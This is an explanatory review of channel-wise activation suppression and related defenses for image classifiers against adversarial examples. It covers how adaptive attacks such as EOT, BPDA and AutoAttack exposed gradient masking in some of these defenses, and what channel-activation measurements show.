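# Defenses That Suppress or Recalibrate Non-Robust Channels, and How They Fared Under Adaptive Attack

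## Adversarial attacks, channels and the measurement of robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. With images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice, but it can make a network label a picture of a cat as a truck. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, put the number of papers on the problem at more than 3,000 and complained that it was often unclear which defenses made networks more robust and which only made the usual attacks fail.

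A convolutional neural network turns a picture into a stack of maps called channels, each of which responds to some pattern. One family of defenses adds a small module to the network that scores the channels for each image, then shrinks, reweights or repairs those that seem likely to carry an attack's effect through to the prediction. The best known are Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), which Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, and Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection, which Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *CIFS*. Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR) followed in 2023, and successors have continued to appear up to 2026. The papers proposing these defenses all reported gains in accuracy under attack. How reliable those gains are depends on how they were measured, and researchers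 in this field have measured robustness incorrectly many times.

### The attacker's limits

Take an image $x$ with true label $y$. An adversarial example is a second image $x+\delta$ that the network misclassifies, where the perturbation $\delta$ stays within a fixed limit:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = 8/255.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm on the left is the largest change to any single number in the image. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every red, green and blue value at once, each by at most 8 steps up or down. Such limits are meant to ensure that the true label stays the same for every image within reach. Croce and colleagues concede that resisting these small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since real attackers need not respect the limit. The setting is also usually "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows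 the network's structure, its weights and any defense it contains.

Most of the experiments use small images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and automobile. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of images the same size. SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of images at 64 by 64 pixels. The networks are mostly ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, and WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and about ten times as many channels in each. Researchers still use this setup. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with both networks and the 8/255 limit.

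### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

An attacker with white-box access can compute how the network's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) changes with each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that raises the loss, and makes it as large as the limit allows:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one pulls the image back inside the limit, an operation written $\Pi$:

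$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

It usually starts from a random point near the original image. PGD-20 means 20 steps, PGD-100 means 100.

Adversarial training (AT) puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

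The inner maximum is the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. When Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM at the full perturbation limit, the networks overfitted to its narrow set of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD. Training against PGD gave a wide residual network that classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 45.8% of images under PGD-20. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on clean images, 7.9 points higher. But adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack, which Yan and colleagues measured at 0% for a normally trained ResNet-18 and 46.6% for an adversarially trained one.

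Two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, recur as baselines. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, which adds a weighted penalty to the loss on clean images for any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed copy. MART weights images that the network misclassifies differently in training from those it classifies correctly.

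### Channels and non-robust features

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces one map, which is high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere, and that map is a channel. The final block of a ResNet-18 outputs 512 of them. Global average pooling then reduces each channel to a single number, its channel activation, by averaging over all $H \times W$ positions:

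$$a_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} f_k(i,j).$$

The last linear layer multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up, once for every class $c$:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{512} w_{k,c}\,a_k.$$

The network predicts the class with the highest score $z_c$. Activations at this point are never negative, so the sign of $w_{k,c}$ determines whether channel $k$ raises or lowers the score for class $c$. A defense at this depth is appealing because any perturbation of the pixels can affect the prediction only through these 512 numbers, and a defender who knew which ones were unreliable could reduce them.

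The notion that some of them deserve distrust goes back to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to real numbers. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

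$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It helps the model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can change it to indicate the wrong class.

The main experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* trained a network on CIFAR-10 images whose labels look wrong to a person. Each image had a small perturbation that made a standard network classify it as some other class, and was relabelled as that class. The new network correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images when the new labels were random, and 43.7% when each class was always relabelled as the same other class. Chance is 10%, so the perturbations must have contained real evidence about the classes.

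Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite constructed counterexamples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. Removing non-robust features would not fix them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and disputes that noise-like features are useful in the way natural image features are.

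Applying the idea to single channels requires a further assumption, which Bai and colleagues state in one sentence, that filters or channels can be robust or non-robust just as features can. Ilyas and colleagues treated the activations of the next-to-last layer as a network's features, but they compared an adversarially trained network with one that was not, and did not sort the channels within a network into robust and non-robust. Bai and colleagues also use "non-robust" differently. A non-robust feature in the 2019 definition is predictive, while the channels that Bai and colleagues call non-robust are seldom activated by natural images and matter less to the prediction.

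There is evidence that robust and non-robust features may not be cleanly separable. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained a network on data in which only non-robust features were useful, then tested it on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt so that only robust features were. If the two kinds were unrelated, the network should have scored about 10%, but it scored between 21% and 39%, depending on how the images were rebuilt. In a stricter control, where the robust features pointed to the wrong class during training, the network still scored between 11% and 32%. They suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of the same patterns that robust features detect, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They studied networks with standard training, so the result may not hold for adversarially trained ones. If it does, suppressing a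 suspect channel also removes some legitimate evidence about the class.

### What an attack result measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is generally intractable, so researchers report the share that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks they ran. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could only lower it.

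The bound can be loose. Gonçalves and colleagues tested one adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four attacks. It scored 56.96% under FGSM, 49.12% under PGD-20, 47.51% under PGD-100 and 44.28% under AutoAttack, the field's standard test. Because the PGD-20 and AutoAttack scores differ by almost five points, a gain of two or three points over a baseline under PGD-20 alone is weak evidence that a defense improves robustness.

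PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. When that probability is close to 1, the gradient all but vanishes and the attack has nothing to follow. The C&W attack, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses the margin between class scores instead:

$$\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y,$$

which turns positive when some wrong class overtakes the right one. In many results tables "C&W" means PGD run on this loss, as it did for Mądry and colleagues.

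Query-based attacks don't use gradients. Square Attack, the most relevant one here, makes random changes to the image, reads the resulting class scores and keeps the changes that help the attack. Such attacks are called "black-box" because they need no knowledge of the network's internals.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these maximizes the cross-entropy loss. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a margin loss that does not change when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth is Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all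 four attacks fail on it, and the attacks need no tuning. For all but one of 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three percentage points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Many of the large drops come from gradient masking, where attacks fail because the gradients are misleading, even though adversarial examples exist. It can be unintentional. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.67% accuracy against their PGD with cross-entropy loss but 40.22% against the full AutoAttack. Its class scores were so large that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made ordinary PGD far more effective.

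*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. According to the paper, a defense's gradients are probably masked if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information. The same is true if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient methods find none. Accuracy should also fall steadily as the limit on the perturbation grows, reaching zero when there is no limit. One defense reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which cannot be right because an attacker with that limit can turn every image into the same flat grey. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial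 Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) cut that defense's accuracy to 5% at a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255.

Passing these checks proves less than researchers who propose defenses tend to suggest. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some masked gradients show none of the symptoms. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. On one network, Croce and colleagues found that Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, which is the black-box symptom on the list. When they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from AutoAttack's figure of 18.50% to 7.40%.

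The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed against a particular defense with full knowledge of how it works, including any added modules. The attacker must use judgment to find which part of the defense makes it effective, choose a loss that rises as the attack gets closer to success, and try again when that fails. Tramèr and colleagues did this for thirteen published defenses and circumvented all of them, although almost all of the original papers had included their own adaptive attacks. They conclude that no fixed procedure can replace this work. Croce and Hein ask only that AutoAttack be the minimum test for a new defense.

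If a network has a module that scores its channels, AutoAttack takes gradients through that module as it does through any other layer, but its losses depend only on the final class scores. An adaptive attacker can target the channel scores directly.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a test of whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defense. They replace the defended network's last layer with a new two-class layer, trained so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the allowed perturbation limit. Then they run the defender's own attack on the modified network. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure against the original network is little evidence that the network is robust. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses failed this test.

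Zimmermann and colleagues judged that, by 2022, adversarial training and its variants were the only general-purpose defenses to have withstood years of adaptive attacks. Plain adversarial training is therefore the baseline that any added module has to beat. Combining the two does not guarantee a gain, since Tramèr and colleagues found many combinations that were less robust than adversarial training alone. The defenses broken in 2018 and 2020 included some that act on a network's activations.

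## Earlier defenses that pruned or denoised activations

Stochastic Activation Pruning and k-Winners-Take-All both set some of a network's activations to zero. Athalye and colleagues attacked the first in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the second in 2020. Adversarial Neural Pruning and Feature Denoising date from the same years and also work on activations, but they build in adversarial training. Unlike CAS, none of the four scores whole channels separately for each image, but they share its premise that a perturbation does its damage inside the network, where a defender can remove it.

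### Pruning activations at random

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, applied Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP) to finished networks without retraining them. They treated attack and defense as a zero-sum game, in which the defender may do best by playing at random. Each time the network processes an image, every layer draws a sample of its own activations. A layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$ draws the $j$-th one with probability

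$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} |h_k|}.$$

The layer makes $r$ draws with replacement, keeps every activation drawn at least once and sets the others to zero. An activation is therefore kept with probability $q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r$. The layer divides each kept activation by $q_j$, which leaves every activation's expected value unchanged. Large activations are usually kept, while small ones are often set to zero. In the main setting, $r$ equals $m$, and the network averages its output over several passes.

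The randomness gets in the way of a gradient attack. Every pass drops a different set of activations, so a gradient from one pass may be useless against the next. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $n$ independent draws $r_i$ of the network's randomness:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y).$$

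A step along this average raises the expected loss over the random draws. Dhillon and colleagues had already attacked their own defense this way, with 10 draws at each step of an iterative attack, and called it Monte Carlo sampling. They used a small 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the perturbation limit in colour steps out of 255.

| Network and attack | Limit 0 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 4 |
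|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, attacked directly | 89.8 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 31.0 |
| SAP, attacked directly | 83.3 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| SAP, given examples made for the undefended network | 83.3 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 50.8 |

In the last row, an attacker who ignored the defense did much better than one who took gradients through it, which is a common sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this gap to iterative attacks being noisier and needing more computation on a random network. They also tried adding other kinds of noise to the weights and activations, but none of it helped, and they did not explain why SAP should be different.

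Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP with EOT, using 10 draws per step. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because the backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero. They reported 9% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and 0% at the usual 0.031.

That attack had been tested on a faulty copy of the defense, an error corrected in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). Guneet Dhillon was the defense's first author, and Nicholas Carlini had written the copy. The copy did not average over several passes, so it was less accurate on clean images. Carlini had doubled the number of draws in each layer to restore the published 83% accuracy, but this dropped fewer activations and so weakened the defense. Against the correct version, averaged over 100 passes, the 2018 attack pushed fewer than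 half of the images into its target class, even after more than 10,000 steps.

A simpler attack still broke SAP. Dhillon and Carlini made adversarial examples on the undefended network and fed them to the defended one, which assigned 70% of them to the target class. They then ran each candidate image forward through the SAP network but computed the gradient on the undefended network, which drops no activations. This is a form of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique from the 2018 paper that replaces a hard-to-differentiate component with an easier approximation on the backward pass only. With perturbations of up to 0.031, accuracy fell to 0.1%. SAP preserves the activations on average, so the defended network behaves much like the original and shares its adversarial examples, which the random dropping had only made harder to find.

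Dhillon and Carlini caution that BPDA is no cure-all. It follows a gradient that is, strictly speaking, wrong, and it often makes attacks worse.

### Keeping only the largest activations

k-Winners-Take-All contains no randomness. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with one that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets all others to zero:

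$$\phi_k(h)_j = \begin{cases} h_j & \text{if } h_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The number $k$ is a fixed share of the layer's outputs, 10% in the version that scored best. The ranking covers every position of every channel at once, so a channel can keep its values in one part of the image and lose them in another.

Unlike most defenses with masked gradients, this one breaks them on purpose. Xiao and colleagues wanted networks whose adversarial examples would be "evasive rather than eliminated". To see how it works, suppose that a tiny change to the image lifts activation $j$ just above activation $i$ at the cutoff. Activation $i$ drops out and $j$ takes its place. Both have nearly the same value $t$, but the next layer multiplies them by different sets of weights, $W_i$ and $W_j$. The input to that layer therefore jumps by about

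$$t\,(W_j - W_i),$$

however small the change to the image was. ReLU causes no such jump, because an activation is at zero when it switches on or off. Keeping fewer activations raises the cutoff $t$ and so tends to make the jumps larger. Xiao and colleagues also proved, for a layer with random weights, that the wider the layer is, the smaller the perturbation needed to change the set of winners. Across a deep network the result is a loss surface broken into many small disconnected pieces. The gradient at an image describes the slope of the piece it happens to lie on and reveals nothing about the jump at the edge.

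Xiao and colleagues argue that training still works because the jumps are much sparser when the weights change than when the image does, and because training sums the loss over many images.

Xiao and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.031. With ordinary training, the lowest accuracy under their attacks was 13.1%, compared with 0% for ReLU. With adversarial training, it was 50.7%, compared with 43.6%. They argued that BPDA could not defeat the defense because it would need a smooth approximation in every layer, and the errors would accumulate. Their black-box tests used only examples transferred from other networks. Tramèr and colleagues objected that such attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same design can differ widely internally, and that Xiao and colleagues had not tried a black-box attack that queries the defended network directly.

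Tramèr and colleagues first ran plain PGD for 400 steps, instead of the 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class along a random direction. The margin stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, and stayed constant again, all within a 0.1% change to the input.

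A useful direction had to come from a wider neighbourhood. At each step they drew random perturbations $\delta_j$ with a standard deviation of 8/255, as large as the whole attack limit, and averaged the gradients on both sides of the image:

$$g(x) \propto \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \Big[\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_j), y) + \nabla_x L(f(x-\delta_j), y)\Big], \qquad M = 20{,}000.$$

Averaging largely cancels the irregularities of individual pieces while preserving the broad trend of the loss. After 100 steps, accuracy fell from the reported 13.1% to 0% for the network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

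This attack takes about two million gradient computations per image. But as Athalye and colleagues point out, a network isn't more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

The same network with ReLU and adversarial training had kept 43.6% accuracy, rather than 0.16%, under the strongest attack that Xiao and colleagues ran on it. k-Winners-Take-All had therefore undone nearly all the protection that adversarial training gives. Adversarial training needs an attack that reliably finds adversarial examples, and PGD could not find them on the discontinuous loss surface that k-Winners-Take-All creates, so the network trained on images that were much less harmful than the worst ones within the perturbation limit.

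Bai and colleagues reran both defenses on CIFAR-10 to compare them with CAS. k-Winners-Take-All had 50.72% accuracy under PGD-20, about the same as plain adversarial training, but 16.72% under PGD with averaged gradients. SAP's accuracy fell from 46.35% to 19.98% under EOT. In both cases, changing how the attacker computed gradients removed more than half of the accuracy. The two lower figures may still overstate the defenses' robustness, because Tramèr and colleagues reduced another k-Winners-Take-All network to 0.16%, and EOT failed against the correct version of SAP.

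### Pruning with a learned mask

Adversarial Neural Pruning removes units for good. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, start from a measure of how far an attack moves each activation. If $z_{lk}$ is the value of feature $k$ in layer $l$ on a clean image, and $\tilde z_{lk}$ its value on the attacked copy, the feature's vulnerability is the average distance between the two:

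$$v_{lk} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|z_{lk} - \tilde z_{lk}\big|.$$

Averaging over the features and layers gives the vulnerability of the network.

The method of Madaan and colleagues has two parts. The first learns a mask over neurons and filters that minimizes the loss on PGD examples, with an extra term that favours removing units. The second adds the network's vulnerability to the loss used to train the weights. The paper describes the method as pruning vulnerable features, but it selects units by the loss on attacked images, not directly by their measured vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, the method removed about three quarters of the units of a VGG-16, an older convolutional network with 16 layers. It removes the same units for every image.

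Madaan and colleagues reported vulnerability next to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at a limit of 0.03:

| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Vulnerability | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.077 | 13.79% |
| Ordinary training with pruning | 0.037 | 14.30% |
| Adversarial training | 0.050 | 49.85% |
| Adversarial training of a Bayesian network | 0.267 | 51.87% |
| Adversarial training from pretrained weights | 0.041 | 52.25% |
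| Adversarial Neural Pruning, both parts | 0.019 | 56.21% |

The headline gain over adversarial training is more than six points, but the pruned networks also began from pretrained weights, so 52.25% is the closer baseline and four points is the fairer estimate. Most of the gain came from the mask, since pruning alone reached 55.63%, while adding the vulnerability term alone reached 51.52%. Unusually for a defense, accuracy on clean images also rose slightly, from 87.50% to 88.18%.

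Low vulnerability does not by itself make a network robust. Pruning without adversarial training reduced vulnerability below that of the adversarially trained network, but accuracy under attack stayed at 14%. The Bayesian network had more than five times the vulnerability of the ordinary adversarially trained one and was slightly more accurate. This is partly because the measure depends on scale. Halving every activation in a layer and doubling the weights applied to them leaves the predictions unchanged but halves that layer's vulnerability. The measure also counts all changes in activations equally, whether or not they affect the prediction.

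Adversarial Neural Pruning showed none of the usual signs of gradient masking. Its accuracy was still 56.16% after 1,000 PGD steps. Accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation limit grew, from 72.33% at 0.01 to 26.90% at 0.07, and examples transferred from another network lowered it less than direct attacks did. But these attacks were all forms of PGD, and running a thousand steps adds little if the loss function is what hinders the attack. A margin loss or a query-based attack would have been a better check. This defense was not among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, so their results neither confirm nor refute the gain.

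### Denoising the feature maps

The fourth defense discards nothing outright. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, observed that a perturbation barely visible in the pixels grows as it passes through the layers, until the feature maps are active all over, including regions with nothing relevant in them. They treated this as noise to filter out. Their best filter, non-local means, replaces the features $x_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions in the map:

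$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} w(x_i, x_j)\, x_j.$$

The weight $w$ is larger for positions whose features match better, and $C(x)$ normalizes the sum. This filter can remove signal along with noise, so the block passes the filtered map through a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position with learned weights. It then adds the result to its original input through a residual connection. This lets the network learn how much of the filtering to use.

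Xie and colleagues added four of these blocks to a ResNet-152 and trained it adversarially on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under 10 steps of PGD, and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000 steps. The blocks are differentiable and contain no randomness, so the attack could take gradients through them. The steady gap of about three points is also reassuring, because it should have shrunk with more steps if the blocks had merely slowed the attack down.

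The ablations suggest that filtering explains only part of the gain. Blocks with the 1×1 convolution but no filter did worse than blocks with any of the filters, even a simple local average, so the extra weights alone do not account for the gain. But removing the 1×1 convolution lowered accuracy to 52.1% under a 10-step attack, slightly below the network with no blocks, and from 45.5% to 36.8% under a 100-step attack. Without the residual connection, the network did not train.

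The blocks also raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images, from 62.32% to 65.30%, almost as much as they raised it under attack. With ordinary training, they made no difference beyond the variation between runs. The blocks may therefore help a network cope with adversarial training in general, rather than remove what a particular attack adds.

In black-box tests, Xie and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all five of the best attacks from a 2017 competition. Adding four denoising blocks raised accuracy from 43.1% to 46.4%. An entry with these blocks throughout a different network then won the defense track of the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers, compared with 40.8% for the runner-up. The entries differed in much more than their blocks, so this lead can't be attributed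 to the blocks alone.

Later tests are less favourable. All the white-box attacks by Xie and colleagues aimed at a wrong class picked at random. With 1,000 classes, this is hard for the attacker because the target is usually unlike the true class. The target for an image of a German shepherd, for example, might be a teapot rather than a Doberman. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, counted any wrong class as a success for the attacker. At the limit of 16/255, the published denoising network kept 7.5% accuracy, but every other network in the comparison was also below 8%, so the low figure reflects the difficulty of the setting more than any particular weakness of the denoising blocks.

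Qin and colleagues trained their own versions at a limit of 4/255, where networks can still do reasonably well. Feature Denoising scored 38.9% and plain adversarial training 39.7%. That difference is about eight of the 1,000 test images and could easily be chance, but the original three-point gain did not reappear. The experiment was not an exact repetition, because their networks used a smoother activation function than ReLU.

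*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) found its transfer attack less effective against the published denoising network, and suggested that the perturbation limit of 16/255, also used in training the network, might be too small for the attack to work well. This result is weak evidence of robustness, for the reason Tramèr and colleagues gave about transfer attacks in general.

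Feature Denoising has therefore not collapsed as SAP and k-Winners-Take-All did, but it is still unclear whether it adds anything to adversarial training. Random dropping in SAP and hard selection in k-Winners-Take-All hid adversarial examples from the attack without removing them. SAP had the same adversarial examples as the undefended network, and the attacker found those of k-Winners-Take-All by averaging over a wide enough neighbourhood.

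## Measurements of how channels respond to attack

Before designing their modules, Bai et al. and Yan et al. compared the 512 last-block channels of a ResNet-18 on natural CIFAR-10 images and on the same images under PGD-20. Both groups examined one network with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. CAS and CIFS are meant to remove the differences that remained in the adversarially trained network.

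### Size and frequency of activation

Bai and colleagues averaged each channel's activation over the natural test images and over their attacked copies. With ordinary training, the averages were generally higher under attack. Adversarial training narrowed the gap, mostly by lowering the activations on attacked images. They found the same pattern in a VGG16, although many more of its channels stayed at zero.

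They then counted how often each channel was active, using the images of a single class. A channel $k$ counts as active on an image $x$ if its activation exceeds 1% of the largest activation among the 512 channels:

$$a_k(x) > 0.01 \cdot \max_j a_j(x).$$

Bai and colleagues sorted the channels from most to least often active on natural images and plotted how often each was active. In the network with ordinary training, the attack flattened this curve, making the usually active channels active less often and the rarely active ones much more often. Adversarial training brought the natural and attacked curves close together, but attacked images still activated many of the rarely used channels, roughly those ranked 350 to 500. They call these channels redundant or non-robust, and designed CAS to suppress them. They report that the flattening also appeared in other classes, and that thresholds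 of 0.5% and 5% did not change the general shape of the curves for the adversarially trained network.

The threshold for counting a channel as active is set relative to the strongest channel. If an attack weakens that channel, the threshold drops, and another channel can start to count as active even though its own activation has not risen. Bai and colleagues warn that, because the threshold moves, frequencies should be compared only within one network. The same caution seems to apply, to a lesser degree, to comparisons between natural and attacked images in one network.

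Frequency is also a poor measure of importance. Bai and colleagues assume that rarely active channels matter little to the prediction, but their count does not account for the last layer's weights for each channel. A channel that is active on only a few images may well determine the predicted class of those images.

They repeated the count on SVHN, where, even after adversarial training, attacked images still often activated the channels ranked 250 to 400. Because adversarial training on ImageNet takes very long, they used two existing ResNet-152 networks for that dataset, one of them adversarially trained. They attacked 5,900 photographs of dogs with 30 steps of PGD at a limit of 16/255. The attack again made activation more uniform in the ordinary network. In the adversarially trained one, the curves for natural and attacked images were closer, but channels were still active more often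 on attacked images. This is evidence that the pattern isn't limited to small images. However, the photographs come from more than a hundred ImageNet classes, so a channel that responds to a single breed would rank as rarely active even if the network relied on it to recognize that breed.

All of these comparisons are plots, read by eye. Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FGAA*, put a number on the similarity, to motivate a module that reweights single activations. If $A(x)$ is the set of channels active on a natural image and $A(x')$ the set active on its attacked copy, the overlap ratio is the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

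$$\mathrm{OR}(x,x') = \frac{|A(x) \cap A(x')|}{|A(x) \cup A(x')|}.$$

On the bird and frog classes of CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled this overlap ratio in a ResNet-18, but a significant gap in activation size remained. These results are compatible because the ratio depends only on which channels pass the threshold, not on how far they exceed it. Bai and colleagues, however, had concluded that adversarial training dealt with the size gap and left only the problem of frequency. Both groups plotted a ResNet-18 under PGD-20, and neither tested whether the remaining gap was larger than the variation between training runs. They may disagree about how small a gap must be to count as closed.

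Kuang and colleagues also argue that networks with higher overlap are more robust, but the accuracy figures behind this claim are questionable. They write that TRADES had the highest overlap and the strongest robustness of the three adversarial training methods they compared. In their results, however, MART was more accurate than TRADES under PGD-20, the attack used for the activation plots (56.17% against 54.12% at the best checkpoint). They also report 56.20% accuracy under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which is higher than any PGD-20 figure they give for it on that dataset. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, so there was probably an error in the evaluation.

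### Channels that count against the true class

Yan and colleagues sorted the channels by their effect on the prediction instead of by frequency. They defined a channel's relevance to a class as the gradient of the class score with respect to the channel's activation. At the last block, this gradient is the weight $w_{k,c}$ in the final linear layer. Channels with a positive weight are "positively relevant", and those with a zero or negative weight are "negatively relevant". For each class, they ordered the 512 channels from highest to lowest weight and plotted each channel's average activation over all of that class's test images.

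With ordinary training, natural images mostly activated the positively relevant channels, while the attack amplified the negatively relevant ones. Adversarial training made the two activation patterns much more similar, but around 150 channels, ranked between 350th and 512th, were still far more active on attacked images than on natural ones. Despite the similar numbers, these may not be the channels that Bai and colleagues singled out, because one ranking is by frequency and the other by weight.

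Yan and colleagues reason that the extra activation lowers the score of the true class. That is correct as arithmetic, but the prediction depends on the true class's lead over its rivals. If an attack changes each activation by $\Delta a_k$, the lead of the true class $y$ over another class $j$ changes by

$$\Delta(z_y - z_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{512} (w_{k,y} - w_{k,j})\,\Delta a_k.$$

Suppose a channel has a weight of −0.2 for "cat" and −0.5 for "dog". Raising its activation lowers both scores but lowers "dog" more, which helps a cat image stay correctly classified. Sorting channels only by their weight for the true class doesn't account for this effect.

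The equation also makes the finding less surprising. An attack that changes the prediction has to make this sum negative, and it can do so only by lowering channels that favour the true class or raising channels that favour the rival. Almost any effective attack should therefore over-activate some channels with low weights for the true class, whether or not those channels are unusually fragile. Multiplying the change in each channel's activation by the difference between its weights for the two classes would show how much of the lost lead it accounts for. Yan and colleagues plotted activations and weights separately, so the size of each contribution is unclear.

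Yan and colleagues also found that accuracy under attack varied widely between classes. Their adversarially trained network kept 46.6% accuracy under PGD-20 overall, but 69.0% on automobiles and only 16.7% on cats. For automobiles, the channels with the largest activations tended to be those with the largest weights. For cats, the most active channels ranked between 26th and 125th by weight, so they supported the right class but were not the best evidence for it. They took this to suggest that matching each channel's activation to its relevance might make a network more robust, and designed CIFS partly to test this.

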